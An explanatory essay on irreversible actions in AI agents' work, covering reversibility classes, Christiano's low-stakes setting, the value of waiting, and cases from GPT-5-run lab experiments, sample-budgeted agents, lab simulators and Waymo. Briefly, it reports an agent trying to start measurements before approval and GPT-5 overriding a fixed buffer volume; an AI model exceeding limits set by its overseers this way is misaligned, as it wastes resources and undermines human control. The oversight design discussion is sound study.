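# Work that requires irreversible action, and how much of AI agents' work it makes up

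## What makes work irreversible by nature

An irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense. Drafting a letter is reversible because the writer can cut a sentence, put it back or throw the page away without affecting anyone else. Once the letter has been sent and the recipient has read it, the sender can't undo that. A sender who finds a mistake can write again to correct it, which is a compensating action, meaning a later action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. Refunds and published corrections are other examples.

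Yet the draft is worth little until someone sends it. Sending it is the irreversible step, the point in a task at which somebody takes an action that can't be undone. Much other work also depends on such a step. A chemist has to use up the sample, a surgeon has to cut, and an employer with one vacancy and forty applicants has to turn people away.

AI systems now both draft messages and send them. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, such as by running code, sending messages or operating machines. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and researchers usually measure agent activity, including the irreversible share, in tool calls. An agent told to write to a supplier might make thirty tool calls to search old correspondence, look up prices and edit the text, and then one more to send it. The distinction between drafting and sending matters for AI safety because some approaches to alignment,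 the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, assume that an AI does not do lasting harm through only a few decisions.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort everything an agent can do into four classes. They separate the agent's context, meaning the text and observations it has gathered, from the state of the outside world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can't always restore the outside world. An action's class depends only on what it does to the outside world.

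| Class | What undoing it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since the world has not changed | Reading a file; querying a database |
| Exactly undoable | A second action that restores the earlier state | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A further action, at a cost, that leaves things acceptable but not as they were | Sending an email, then a correction; cancelling a ticket for a fee |
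| Permanent | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment; deleting unique data without a backup |

Zhai and colleagues use the word "irreversible" only for the permanent class. But a compensable action is also irreversible in one sense, because sending a correction to a letter does not unsend the original. The difference is that something useful can still be done after a compensable action.

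If a user changes their mind halfway through a task, actions that had no effect need no undoing, and exactly undoable ones take a little work to reverse. A compensable action that conflicts with the new request causes some loss that no planning can avoid, and a permanent one makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full. These results follow directly from the definitions, but Zhai and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from them. Even a more capable model cannot recall an email that has arrived. Only changing the tools or the workflow reduces the loss, for instance by adding a way to cancel or moving the irreversible step later.

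In their experiment, an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-V3 carried out simulated tasks such as planning an event. They changed the request partway through and had a second language model score the outcome from 1 to 5. One version of the agent compensated for everything it had done and started again. When all the available tools were in the two harmless classes, it scored 3.93, about the same as an agent that knew the revised request from the beginning (3.89). When only a quarter of the tools were harmless, the restarting agent scored 2.67 and the other 3.36. Some of that gap arose because the restarting agent sometimes hit a cap on the number of steps, so the scores give only a rough idea of the effect of irreversibility.

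Database engineers met the problem decades earlier. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes how a computer can treat a group of changes as all or nothing, so that either every change takes effect or none does. This works for "protected" actions, which the system can reverse, but not for "real" ones, such as dispensing cash or moving the surfaces on an aircraft's wing. Software cannot take back banknotes once a customer has them. Gray also counted it as a real action when the system commits, or accepts a set of changes for good. Nothing physical prevents a reversal at that point, but users rely on the commitment, and from then on only a further transaction can alter its effect. An employer who has underpaid someone, for example, pays an additional sum, and the record keeps both payments.

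The example of the underpaid worker also shows that an action's class depends on its circumstances. Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as permanent, but a payer can often ask for the money back if they know the recipient, though not if they sent it to a fraudster. Many actions also change class over time. For example, a booking that is free to cancel until Friday may be impossible to cancel on Saturday.

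### A test for intrinsic irreversibility

Work is intrinsically irreversible if undoing the effect of its irreversible step would make the work lose its value. In such work, the customer is paying for the irreversible action itself. Some irreversible actions instead result only from how somebody does a job, as when an agent overwrites the only copy of a spreadsheet even though the job didn't require it.

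It only makes sense to ask whether work is irreversible by nature if the work includes an irreversible step. Losing value when undone doesn't make work irreversible, since that happens with almost any work. A deleted draft is useless, for example, but drafting is reversible because the writer can delete or restore the text at will.

Whether deleting data is intrinsically irreversible work depends on the purpose. When an agent deletes a large file to free disk space, the value lies in the free space, and losing the contents is a side effect. If the agent first copies the file to cheap storage elsewhere, the disk still has room and somebody can restore the contents, so the work is not intrinsically irreversible. But when a customer asks a company to erase their personal records, the loss of the contents is the service, and a hidden backup would defeat it.

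Sending an invoice is intrinsically irreversible, because its value lies in the customer's knowing what they owe. If the sender could erase it from the customer's memory and files, nobody would pay. Intrinsically irreversible actions can still be easy to repair, though, and sending an invoice is harmless in most cases because compensation works so well. Gray recalled an old bookkeeping rule that one never alters the books. Instead, the accountant marks the error and makes a new entry to offset it. A credit note does this for a mistaken invoice.

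Crash tests are a problem for a literal reading, because the measurements would keep their value even if an engineer could fully restore the wrecked car. But the cameras and sensors record how the body crumples, and an impact gentle enough to leave no lasting mark would not show how the car behaves in a serious collision. The engineer cannot get the measurements without the damage, and in that sense the work is intrinsically irreversible. A computer simulation can reduce the number of cars an engineer wrecks, but it is a different piece of work, and the reasons for trusting its results are different.

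Designers can use the test to tell which irreversible actions they can remove. Backups and undo functions deal with the accidental ones. When the work is intrinsically irreversible, a safeguard that blocks every irreversible action also blocks the work. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built roughly this type of safeguard in *POLAR*. Their filter sits between an agent and its tools, looks for a way to reverse each proposed change, and blocks the tool call if it finds no good one. It scores each step from 0 to 1, where 1 means full recovery. A sequence of steps gets the lowest score of any step in it, and any score below 0.8 fails.

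Kang and colleagues tested the filter with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. It raised the average task score in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. Weaker models improved on airline bookings, but the model with the best unfiltered airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and the two strongest models had even larger drops in the shop. Kang and colleagues caution that the task score does not directly measure prevented harm. The experiment does not establish why the scores changed, but the losses are what one would expect if many of the blocked calls had been correct.

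### Three sources of irreversibility

Actions are irreversible for different reasons, and the reason largely determines what a careful person can do about it. The simplest reason is that the action uses up material, as when a chemist reacts a sample, a crash test wrecks a car, or a surgeon removes tissue. The damage then depends on how much of the material is left. Losing one of a hundred identical samples does little harm, but losing a patient's only biopsy may end the inquiry.

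In other cases, the action can't be undone because somebody has learned something. More supply doesn't help here, because information spreads. A reader of an email can forward it, a reader of a published result can build on it, and a negotiator who has heard the other side's lowest price will not forget it. A correction only adds to what people already know, and it reaches only some of those who saw the original. This can happen without anything going physically wrong, and the same words may be harmless or very harmful depending on who reads them.

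An action can also create a legal or social fact, such as a signed contract, a hire or an accepted court filing. Gray took the idea of a transaction from contract law and illustrated it with a church wedding, where the couple may negotiate for years but a few words spoken in front of a minister change their standing. People can undo such facts because people made them, which makes them look easier to reverse than a broken sample. But the person who took the step can rarely undo it alone, because the other party has to agree or a court has to order it. Even then, the reversal may not fully restore the earlier state, since a divorced couple has still been married.

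The filter that Kang and colleagues built reflects part of this scheme. It gives a score of zero to actions that consume something for good and to actions with side effects outside the system, which correspond fairly closely to used-up matter and to information that has got out. It has no separate category for legal and social facts. That may not matter much for a booking system, since cancellation rules allow most such facts to be undone for a fee, but an agent that negotiates contracts would need such a category.

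An action is often irreversible for more than one reason. A letter of acceptance informs its reader and binds its sender. A refund for surgery returns the payment but doesn't undo the change to the patient's body. Compensation therefore has to address each effect separately, and it may succeed for one and fail for another. The legal scholar Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes losses as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedies fall short, and adds that outsiders may never know whether they do. This is mostly a problem of knowledge and standing. An accountant can check that a credit note cancels an invoice, but it is unclear who could check that an apology has repaired a reputation.

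### Irreversible does not mean high-stakes

An action can be irreversible without being dangerous. This is clearest in the low-stakes setting, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's term for a situation in which no small number of decisions matters much. People there care only about a system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano offered this as an easier part of the alignment problem to solve first, and did not claim that the world is like that.

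In the formal version, ρ is the most that any single decision can change the expected value of the future, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The delay before the developers can train the system on what has just happened is k, measured in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total value to fall short of a well-aligned system's by at most an amount proportional to ρk√T.

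Suppose a decision can do at most 10 dollars of damage and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the shortfall is on the order of 10 × 100 × 1,000, or 1 million dollars (ignoring a constant factor), against 10 million if every decision went wrong. Over a hundred million decisions, it is on the order of 10 million, against a worst case of a billion. As the developers retrain the system after its errors, those errors become a smaller and smaller share of its decisions. But if a single decision can cost 50 million dollars, the same formula gives a limit too large to guarantee anything.

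This definition doesn't consider whether an action can be undone. The quantity ρ measures how much a decision matters, so an irreversible action with a small ρ fits the low-stakes setting. For example, a robot that fills one well of a laboratory plate uses up its contents for good, but few laboratories would notice the loss. Reversible actions can also have high stakes. If an agent locks every customer of a bank out of their accounts, it can restore access exactly, but the bank may still lose a fortune from an afternoon's lockout.

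Small irreversible actions can add up to high stakes when an agent takes many of them during the delay k, before anyone can retrain it. For example, an agent could send the same wrong letter to 100,000 people within an hour. The product ρk, which is the damage that AI systems can do before the developers can correct them, therefore has to stay small. Even a low-stakes setting doesn't guarantee safety. Christiano pointed out that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of tiny changes, each too obscure for people to understand, without any single decision that anyone would call a disaster.

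The bank's lost afternoon shows that "irreversible" is a loose word. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observed that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time flows in one direction. Sunstein distinguishes two narrower meanings. In the first, an irreversible step reduces flexibility by closing off choices that would have been worth keeping open for an uncertain future. One can calculate the value of that flexibility, at least in simple cases. In the second, the step destroys something unique that no payment replaces, and this uniqueness affects how high the stakes are.

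### The value of waiting

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. Acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so someone who has to choose between acting now and never acting should act. But if they can give up 1 to wait and learn how the action would turn out, they will act only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average.

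The advantage of waiting disappears if an undo can reduce the loss from 30 to 3. Acting now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, slightly more than waiting. In general, waiting is better when the loss from waiting is smaller than the expected loss from acting now, which is the probability that things go wrong times the loss from accepting the result or fixing it. In the example, that expected loss is 6 without an undo and 0.6 with one. The loss from waiting is 1, so waiting is better only without an undo. For the same reason, a good writer revises a letter before sending it but does not agonise over each sentence of a draft.

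Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Someone who compares the average benefits of developing now with those of leaving the land alone, but ignores that they will know more later, underrates the case for leaving it alone. The correction for this error is called quasi-option value. In the example, it is the 6 gained by avoiding a 0.2 chance of losing 30, before subtracting any loss from waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the result against a critic who had confused two quantities. The chance to learn never counts against waiting, but waiting can still be worse overall if the benefits of acting at once are large enough, so irreversibility counts against acting without ruling it out.

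Economists later applied the same reasoning to firms. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a factory that costs 800 dollars and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 dollars today, and from next year on will sell for either 150 or 50, with equal probability. Building now yields a net value of 300 dollars at an interest rate of 10 per cent. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has risen, yields 386, even though the firm forgoes a year's sales. If the factory cost less than 642 dollars, the firm should build at once, because the forgone sales would be worth more than the benefit of waiting. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed this into a general theory of investment, which covers hiring and new products as well as equipment.

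Waiting has this value only if the step is irreversible, the opportunity survives the delay, and it is possible to learn something in the meantime. In Pindyck's examples, the choice is now or never because a lease is about to expire or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. An offer in a negotiation may lapse in the same way. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing where further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

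Waiting can be worthwhile even if the check is imperfect. If the check in the example catches only half of the bad cases and never blocks a good one, waiting is worth 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, still twice the value of acting now. For an agent, the check might be a test run, a second model that reviews the message, or a person who approves it. A holding period allows such checks after the agent has finished, because it delays the effect of a decision and lets someone cancel in the meantime. For example, an email could leave the outbox ten minutes after the agent presses "send". The delay is useful only if a person or program checks the message during that time.

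### Where only acting yields the information

Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which the act itself produces the information. Their example is oil off the coast of California. However long a company studies the sea floor, it will probably have to drill to find out whether a structure holds oil in commercial quantities. When only the irreversible act can produce the information, a company can't learn it by waiting, and the prospect of learning becomes a reason to act.

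How much to do at first depends on how much one must do to learn the outcome. Fisher and Hanemann stress this point because an exploratory well is much smaller than an oil field. In the earlier example, an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. Suppose waiting can't reveal which will happen, but a trial at one tenth of the scale can. If the trial goes well, one completes the action and gains 10 in total. If it goes badly, one stops, having lost 3. The expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, the same as taking the full action with the option to undo it for a loss of 3. A small irreversible trial can therefore replace an undo if the trial is representative and the bad outcome shrinks with the scale. Drugs with rare side effects meet neither condition very well.

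Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was more common in the environmental decisions they were considering, because biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down. Whether other kinds of work allow independent learning is an open question, and tasks fall into two patterns depending on the answer.

The first pattern is the single final step, in which reversible preparation ends in one irreversible action. The letter is an example. Nearly everything relevant to deciding whether to send it, such as the facts, the wording and a colleague's opinion, is available beforehand. An agent can work for hours before it has any lasting effect on the world, and a reviewer who wants to prevent harm knows which tool call to watch.

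In the pattern of repeated steps, each irreversible action provides information needed for the next one. A chemist who does not know how a compound will react uses some of it up to find out, then chooses the next experiment based on the result. The irreversible part cannot be left until the end, because the work cannot progress without it. A reviewer who checks only the last step does so after most of the material is gone. The remaining safeguards are to make each step small, to order the steps so that those that use little material provide the most information, and to keep enough in reserve to survive several failures.

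## Laboratory experiments that use up their samples

Laboratory work mostly proceeds in repeated steps, because a scientist has to use up some material to learn what to try next. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had left many of these decisions to OpenAI's language model GPT-5. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and robots at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston carried them out.

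The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses lysate, the contents of burst bacteria, instead of living cells. Lysate still contains the machinery for building proteins, so when a technician adds DNA that encodes a protein, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients, the mixture produces that protein. The ingredients affect one another in so many ways that researchers can't identify the best recipe from theory alone. The test protein glows green, so a machine can estimate the yield from the brightness.

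Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the cycle in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 wrote recipes for a plastic plate with 384 small wells, enough for 78 recipes in four copies each plus standards and controls. Software checked the design, and the robots then dispensed the ingredients, usually kept the plate warm for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then wrote notes on the results and designed the next batch. The model's part took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

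The software check rejected any design the laboratory couldn't carry out, for example because a reagent was unavailable or a volume was out of range. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed, since some would fail the check. A rejected design wasted only computing time, because the irreversible step came later, when the robots mixed the ingredients.

Ginkgo's staff still wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and found better ways to make the lysate.

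| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results, only what GPT-5 knew from training |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | The results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents, many of them GPT-5's own suggestions |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, data tools and the paper behind the previous record; better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method |
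| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for scoring GPT-5's reasoning |

Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes over six months, but their counts for the separate rounds add up to only 28,008 recipes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes, and the discussion at the end of the preprint gives similar figures. Neither document explains the difference. The preprint's figure of almost 150,000 data points fits 480 plates (480 × 78 × 4 = 149,760) better than 580.

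Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford set the previous record. Its mixture cost 1,676 dollars per litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein per litre, so each gram cost 698 dollars. The best new recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre at 422 dollars per gram, or about 1,283 dollars per litre. The new mixture was 23 per cent cheaper and produced 27 per cent more protein, which together cut the cost per gram by 40 per cent.

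It is hard to tell how much of this came from the experiments GPT-5 designed. Performance jumped in round 4, when the model first saw the Stanford paper and the staff switched to better DNA and lysate. The trade publication R&D World reported that Jewett called the new recipe "broadly similar" to the Stanford one. But GPT-5 had proposed several of the ingredients behind the Stanford result before it saw the paper. Reading the paper used up no samples, so even in this type of work, some of the learning doesn't depend on irreversible steps.

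### The stakes of a single well

Each well held 20 microlitres, so 150,000 wells held about 3 litres. At the Stanford mixture's price, the contents of one well cost about 3 cents and those of all the wells about 5,000 dollars, excluding plates, robots and staff. Running the experiment in each well was intrinsically irreversible, because the mixture had to react before its yield could be measured.

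This is close to Christiano's low-stakes setting. A failure in one ordinary well would have wasted a few cents at most, and the team could correct the design after each round, if not sooner. If all 146 plates in the largest round had failed, they would have wasted about $1,500 worth of mixture.

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in only two plates after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, which overfilled the wells. The team then changed the software check to catch this error. In the other, a mistake in converting nanolitres to microlitres left the wells with only two sugars, so they produced no protein. Scientific American gives a different account of what is probably the first plate, in which GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water and the technicians noticed but ran the experiment anyway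 at a slightly larger volume. Running it was reasonable because a plate's worth of mixture costs about 10 dollars.

A well can also be wasted if its result is too imprecise to use. Early in round 1, the four copies of a recipe often differed so much that their standard deviation was more than 40 per cent of their average. Averaging four copies halves the error, but that still left more than 20 per cent, too much to tell a good recipe from a slightly better one. The staff diluted some reagents and changed others that were forming solids, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. Without those changes, the laboratory would have needed about 22 copies of each recipe to match the precision of four copies at the lower variation, because the number of copies needed grows with the square of the variation.

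A small trial also has to resemble the larger reaction it stands in for, and the wells did so only partly. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in a 2-millilitre tube but only 0.29 in a well, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another recipe yielded much more than that in a well, at 0.78 grams per litre, but less in a tube, at 2.77. The team therefore had to use the wells only to narrow the choice of recipes, and then choose among the promising ones by retesting them by hand in a much smaller number of tube experiments.

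### Material that nobody can replace

Other laboratories work with samples they can't reorder. Suppose a hospital has 50 microlitres of fluid from a patient and each test uses 5. The laboratory can run ten tests, whereas a plate like GPT-5's would need 1,560 microlitres at the same volume per well. If the laboratory ran each test four times, as in the protein experiments, to protect against chance, it would have enough fluid for only two different tests.

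Pathologists diagnosing lung cancer from a small biopsy try to limit the number of stains, because each one uses a slice of tissue that a later genetic test may need. Archaeologists have to drill or grind away part of an ancient bone to extract DNA from it. Museums commonly require a written application first, covering the question, the method and the amount of material. In 2021 a group of archaeologists, curators and geneticists from 31 countries published guidelines for DNA research on human remains. The group called on researchers to write a detailed plan before they start, minimise damage and make the data available afterwards, which lets others re-examine a result without drilling again.

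NASA rations the 382 kilograms of rock and soil that the Apollo astronauts brought back from the Moon. Scientists apply for a sample and justify the amount, and reviewers assess the request. NASA also left some samples unopened for decades. In 2022 it opened a tube that astronauts had sealed on the Moon in 1972, so that scientists could study the contents with instruments developed since then. Waiting had quasi-option value because the sample lost little in the meantime and the methods improved.

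Under all these rules, somebody other than the experimenter approves a limited amount for a stated purpose before any of it is used. A developer can set the same type of limit for an agent. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built one for an instrument that separates a liquid mixture and identifies its molecules by their mass. Each measurement, called an injection, draws a little liquid from a well in a plate. The plate held 28 reactions that people had prepared, and the agent had to find which made the most of an orange dye.

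Before the agent starts, a researcher approves the goal, the method, the volume of each injection, the number of injections and the wells it may use. A separate switch allows the agent to act. The agent can then choose and order measurements without asking again, but it can't send commands directly to the instrument. Software on the laboratory's server and the instrument's computer checks each request. At one stage the researcher sent no message for almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

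In the project's main chat room, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to start measuring before the researcher had turned on the switch. Three would have measured a well already in the queue, and three repeated an identical request. The agent submitted 31 injections in all. If each took one tool call, about one call in fifteen used up sample, and the rest were for reading, calculating and planning.

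The limit was easy to get around. About 20 minutes after approving 20 injections, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the number to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went straight into the database without a new approval. This did no harm because anyone could make the plate again. A museum with irreplaceable samples would want the software to refuse such a change until a second person agreed.

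Liu and colleagues then tested how well the agent chooses wells when it can make only a few injections. They replayed the stored measurements through a simulated instrument, which revealed a well's result only when the agent chose that well. With four injections, the agent found the well with the best reaction in two of three attempts, compared with a 14 per cent chance for random choice. With eight or more, it always found the best well, typically around the seventh injection. But in the one attempt where it was allowed to measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at the 21st.

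The 23 replays all used one plate and one model, and a standard statistical search method might perform equally well. Still, they suggest that a tight limit can improve an agent's choices as well as protect the sample. They also show a safe way to test an agent before trusting it with rare material, since a replay uses up nothing.

### What a simulated run can catch

A budget limits how much an agent uses but doesn't prevent it from wasting what it has. To reduce waste, laboratories have begun to test each procedure in software first. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that maintains a digital copy of the robot's bench, with the position of each plate, the volume in each well and the number of unused pipette tips. When an agent proposes a set of commands, VERID duplicates this copy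 and runs the commands on the duplicate, skipping the waiting times. It sends the commands to the robot only if the simulated run succeeds.

The simulated run is mainly bookkeeping. It can detect when a command would draw from an empty well, overfill a well, pipette into a plate with its lid on or run out of tips. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID rejected the move. The agent switched to seven tips, and nothing collided.

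The automated laboratory AutoDNA uses a similar rehearsal. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and their collaborators described the laboratory in *Nature* in November 2026. One group of AI agents searches the literature, designs the procedure and writes code for more than 20 types of instrument, and the system runs the code in a simulation before using the instruments. In one case, according to the Chinese technology site NetEase Tech (网易科技, *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature*, 2026), the simulation showed that the code would try to measure a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument.

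All of these errors are visible in the commands and the state of the bench, so finding them beforehand takes almost no effort. The software check in the GPT-5 experiment worked the same way but with less information. It had the permitted volumes and ingredients but did not track the contents of the wells as the robots filled them.

Checks of this type mostly test whether the laboratory can carry out an experiment, not whether it should. Even a well with 3 cents' worth of ingredients is low-stakes only if its contents are harmless. Liu and colleagues' software does not assess chemical hazards. VERID has rules against some dangerous combinations of reagents, but Delley and colleagues describe automatic screening of requests to make DNA as a future addition. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, makes the same distinction about AutoDNA and notes that automation could lower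 the barriers to hazardous biology as well as to useful research.

### What only the physical run reveals

A simulation can't predict an effect its designers left out. In the first of VERID's tests, the agent had to dilute food dye by half eleven times in a row. The commands passed the simulated run, but on the real bench the robot placed its tips at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled, and some tips pressed against the plastic and became partly blocked. For most of the dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2. If a factor of 1.45 held for all eleven steps, the last well would contain dye at about 1/60 of its original strength instead of the planned 1/2,048.

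The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A human operator found the full cause by watching a video of the wells from the side. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed the liquid from bottom to top, the average factors were between 1.92 and 1.99.

In the second test, the eighth pipette channel seemed to deliver too little dye. The agent had stirred a trough with the other seven, and dye left inside their tips later washed into the wells, adding about 41 per cent to the intended amount. The agent found the cause by keeping the first tip dry instead of the eighth, which moved the apparent fault to the first channel. Repeating the original procedure would only have reproduced the error, but changing it to find the cause still used up more wells and material.

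These tests used food dye and water because they cost very little and behave enough like many biological liquids to expose faults in the pipetting. A laboratory with a rare sample can likewise practise on something cheap until the procedure works. The practice runs are also irreversible, but the expected mistakes use up material that is easy to replace. They can't reveal every problem, since a patient's blood may clot or stick to plastic in ways that coloured water doesn't.

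Even if the samples are handled perfectly, an experiment can leave the scientific question open. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Google's project, describes a search for molecules that recognise the muscle protein myoglobin. The system identified an apparently better one, but a control experiment showed that it did not actually recognise myoglobin. The system then adjusted its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

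A second model's opinion may not help much either. In the first three rounds of the protein experiment, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, criticised and scored GPT-5's designs, and the team used the scores to select plates. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in rounds 4 and 5, when the team dropped the scoring. Smith and colleagues did not run a proper comparison, so the scores may have had some value. But if a model could reliably predict which mixture would yield the most protein, the team would have had much less reason to fill 150,000 wells.

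Only the physical run can answer such questions, so a laboratory has to decide how to divide its material between rounds. In VERID's third test, an agent had one 96-well plate to work out the composition of four unknown dye mixtures. One version of the agent made all its measurements in a single round, and another looked at its results and planned again. Their scores measure how far their predictions were from the truth, so zero is perfect.

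| Challenge | One round | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 205 | 85 |
| Second | 142 | 307 |
| Third, with notes from the second | 162 | 58 |

Working in several rounds gave better results in two of the three challenges. In the second challenge, the agent used its later rounds to add tiny amounts of concentrated dye, which the robot couldn't measure accurately and the camera couldn't read. The next agent received notes about these limits and did best of all. Three challenges are too few to estimate the size of the advantage, but they illustrate that holding material back can help and that an agent can still waste what it saved.

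### Stopping when something breaks

The remaining safeguard is to halt the work when a fault occurs partway through. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials from powders and had to correct a prominent early paper about them, runs overnight without staff. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work halts and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, looks through the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem remotely. A spilled sample is still lost, but halting keeps the robots from processing an empty cup and recording a meaningless result.

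Halting an experiment preserves the remaining work only if that work can wait. A dry powder in a cup will often be much the same in the morning, but reactions in liquid continue while the machines are stopped. If a sample spoils within an hour, halting at midnight may be no better than failing. Ginkgo's laboratory had a mild version of this problem when busy machines left some plates in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20.

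A record of completed steps can also save material when an experiment is interrupted. During VERID's second test, a communication failure interrupted work on the last of four dyes. The digital copy of the bench had recorded what the robot had already done, so the agent resumed from that point and did not have to use more dye to repeat the first three.

This matters more as procedures become longer. AutoDNA stored a digital message in 78 strands of DNA and read it back correctly in a run of 11,382 hardware operations over 203.5 hours. People mostly cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them, though Turner notes that a few equipment failures in the project needed human help. If each operation in such a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining everything, the run would succeed about 32 per cent of the time. In the protein experiment, by contrast, a bad well did not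 affect the wells around it.

Chemists have long tolerated chains like this by working with many copies. In a separate experiment, AutoDNA's best procedure for building DNA successfully added a unit to a strand 97.8 per cent of the time, on average. At that rate, only about a third of strands would be complete after 50 additions, which is acceptable when the tube holds an enormous number of them. A robot that carries a patient's only sample through a long procedure has no spare to use if a step fails.

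Robots can also fail when the plan is right. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, includes a task in which the robot has to reach a target load by adding the correct weight to a scale. A system based on GPT chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Dropping a vial would be harder to recover from than dropping a metal weight, because the vial may have held the entire sample.

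Before loading a rare sample, a laboratory therefore needs to know that it can stop the experiment. Liu and colleagues built an agent with an emergency stop that blocks further submissions until a person releases it. They never used the stop during the physical experiment, and they have not yet tested whether a predefined fault would pause the work and bring in a person to decide what to do next.

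## Driving, surgery and other physical operations

A laboratory can stop a robot overnight and find many of its samples unchanged, but a car in traffic can't wait like that. At 30 miles per hour it covers about 13 metres every second, so it would travel about 40 metres if a person took three seconds to look at a camera image and approve a turn.

Driverless cars nevertheless do irreversible work on a large scale. The American company Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A passenger who arrives at the wrong address can ride back, but a car that has turned across oncoming traffic can't undo the turn, because other drivers have already reacted to it. The work is intrinsically irreversible, because undoing every such movement would leave the passenger where they started. It also proceeds in repeated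 steps, since the car often has to edge past a parked van to see what is behind it.

### Limits instead of approval

Nobody can approve each manoeuvre a self-driving car makes, so people set limits in advance, such as the areas and types of road where it may drive. The software chooses every movement within those limits. The agent that measured dye samples also worked within preset limits, but it could take minutes to make a choice, while a car often has less than a second.

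When the software can't interpret a scene, the car can slow down. This gives it more time to observe and makes any collision less severe, since halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. The car can also stop and request help. Waymo employs remote helpers who give the car information about unusual situations while its software keeps driving. A helper often has time to answer only because the car has already slowed or stopped.

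Stopping is less safe where other drivers don't expect it, especially on a freeway. Waymo's crash counts include collisions where another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of its roughly 180 injury crashes. Waymo had 48 per cent fewer of these collisions than human drivers would have had, compared with a 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes at intersections. The totals don't show how many of the front-to-rear collisions followed an unexpected stop, but they suggest that caution is less effective at preventing this type of crash than others.

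### What 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

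The human figure comes from police records and estimates of the miles that passenger cars drive in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates differ between districts. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32 per cent of them to the police. Without this second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower.

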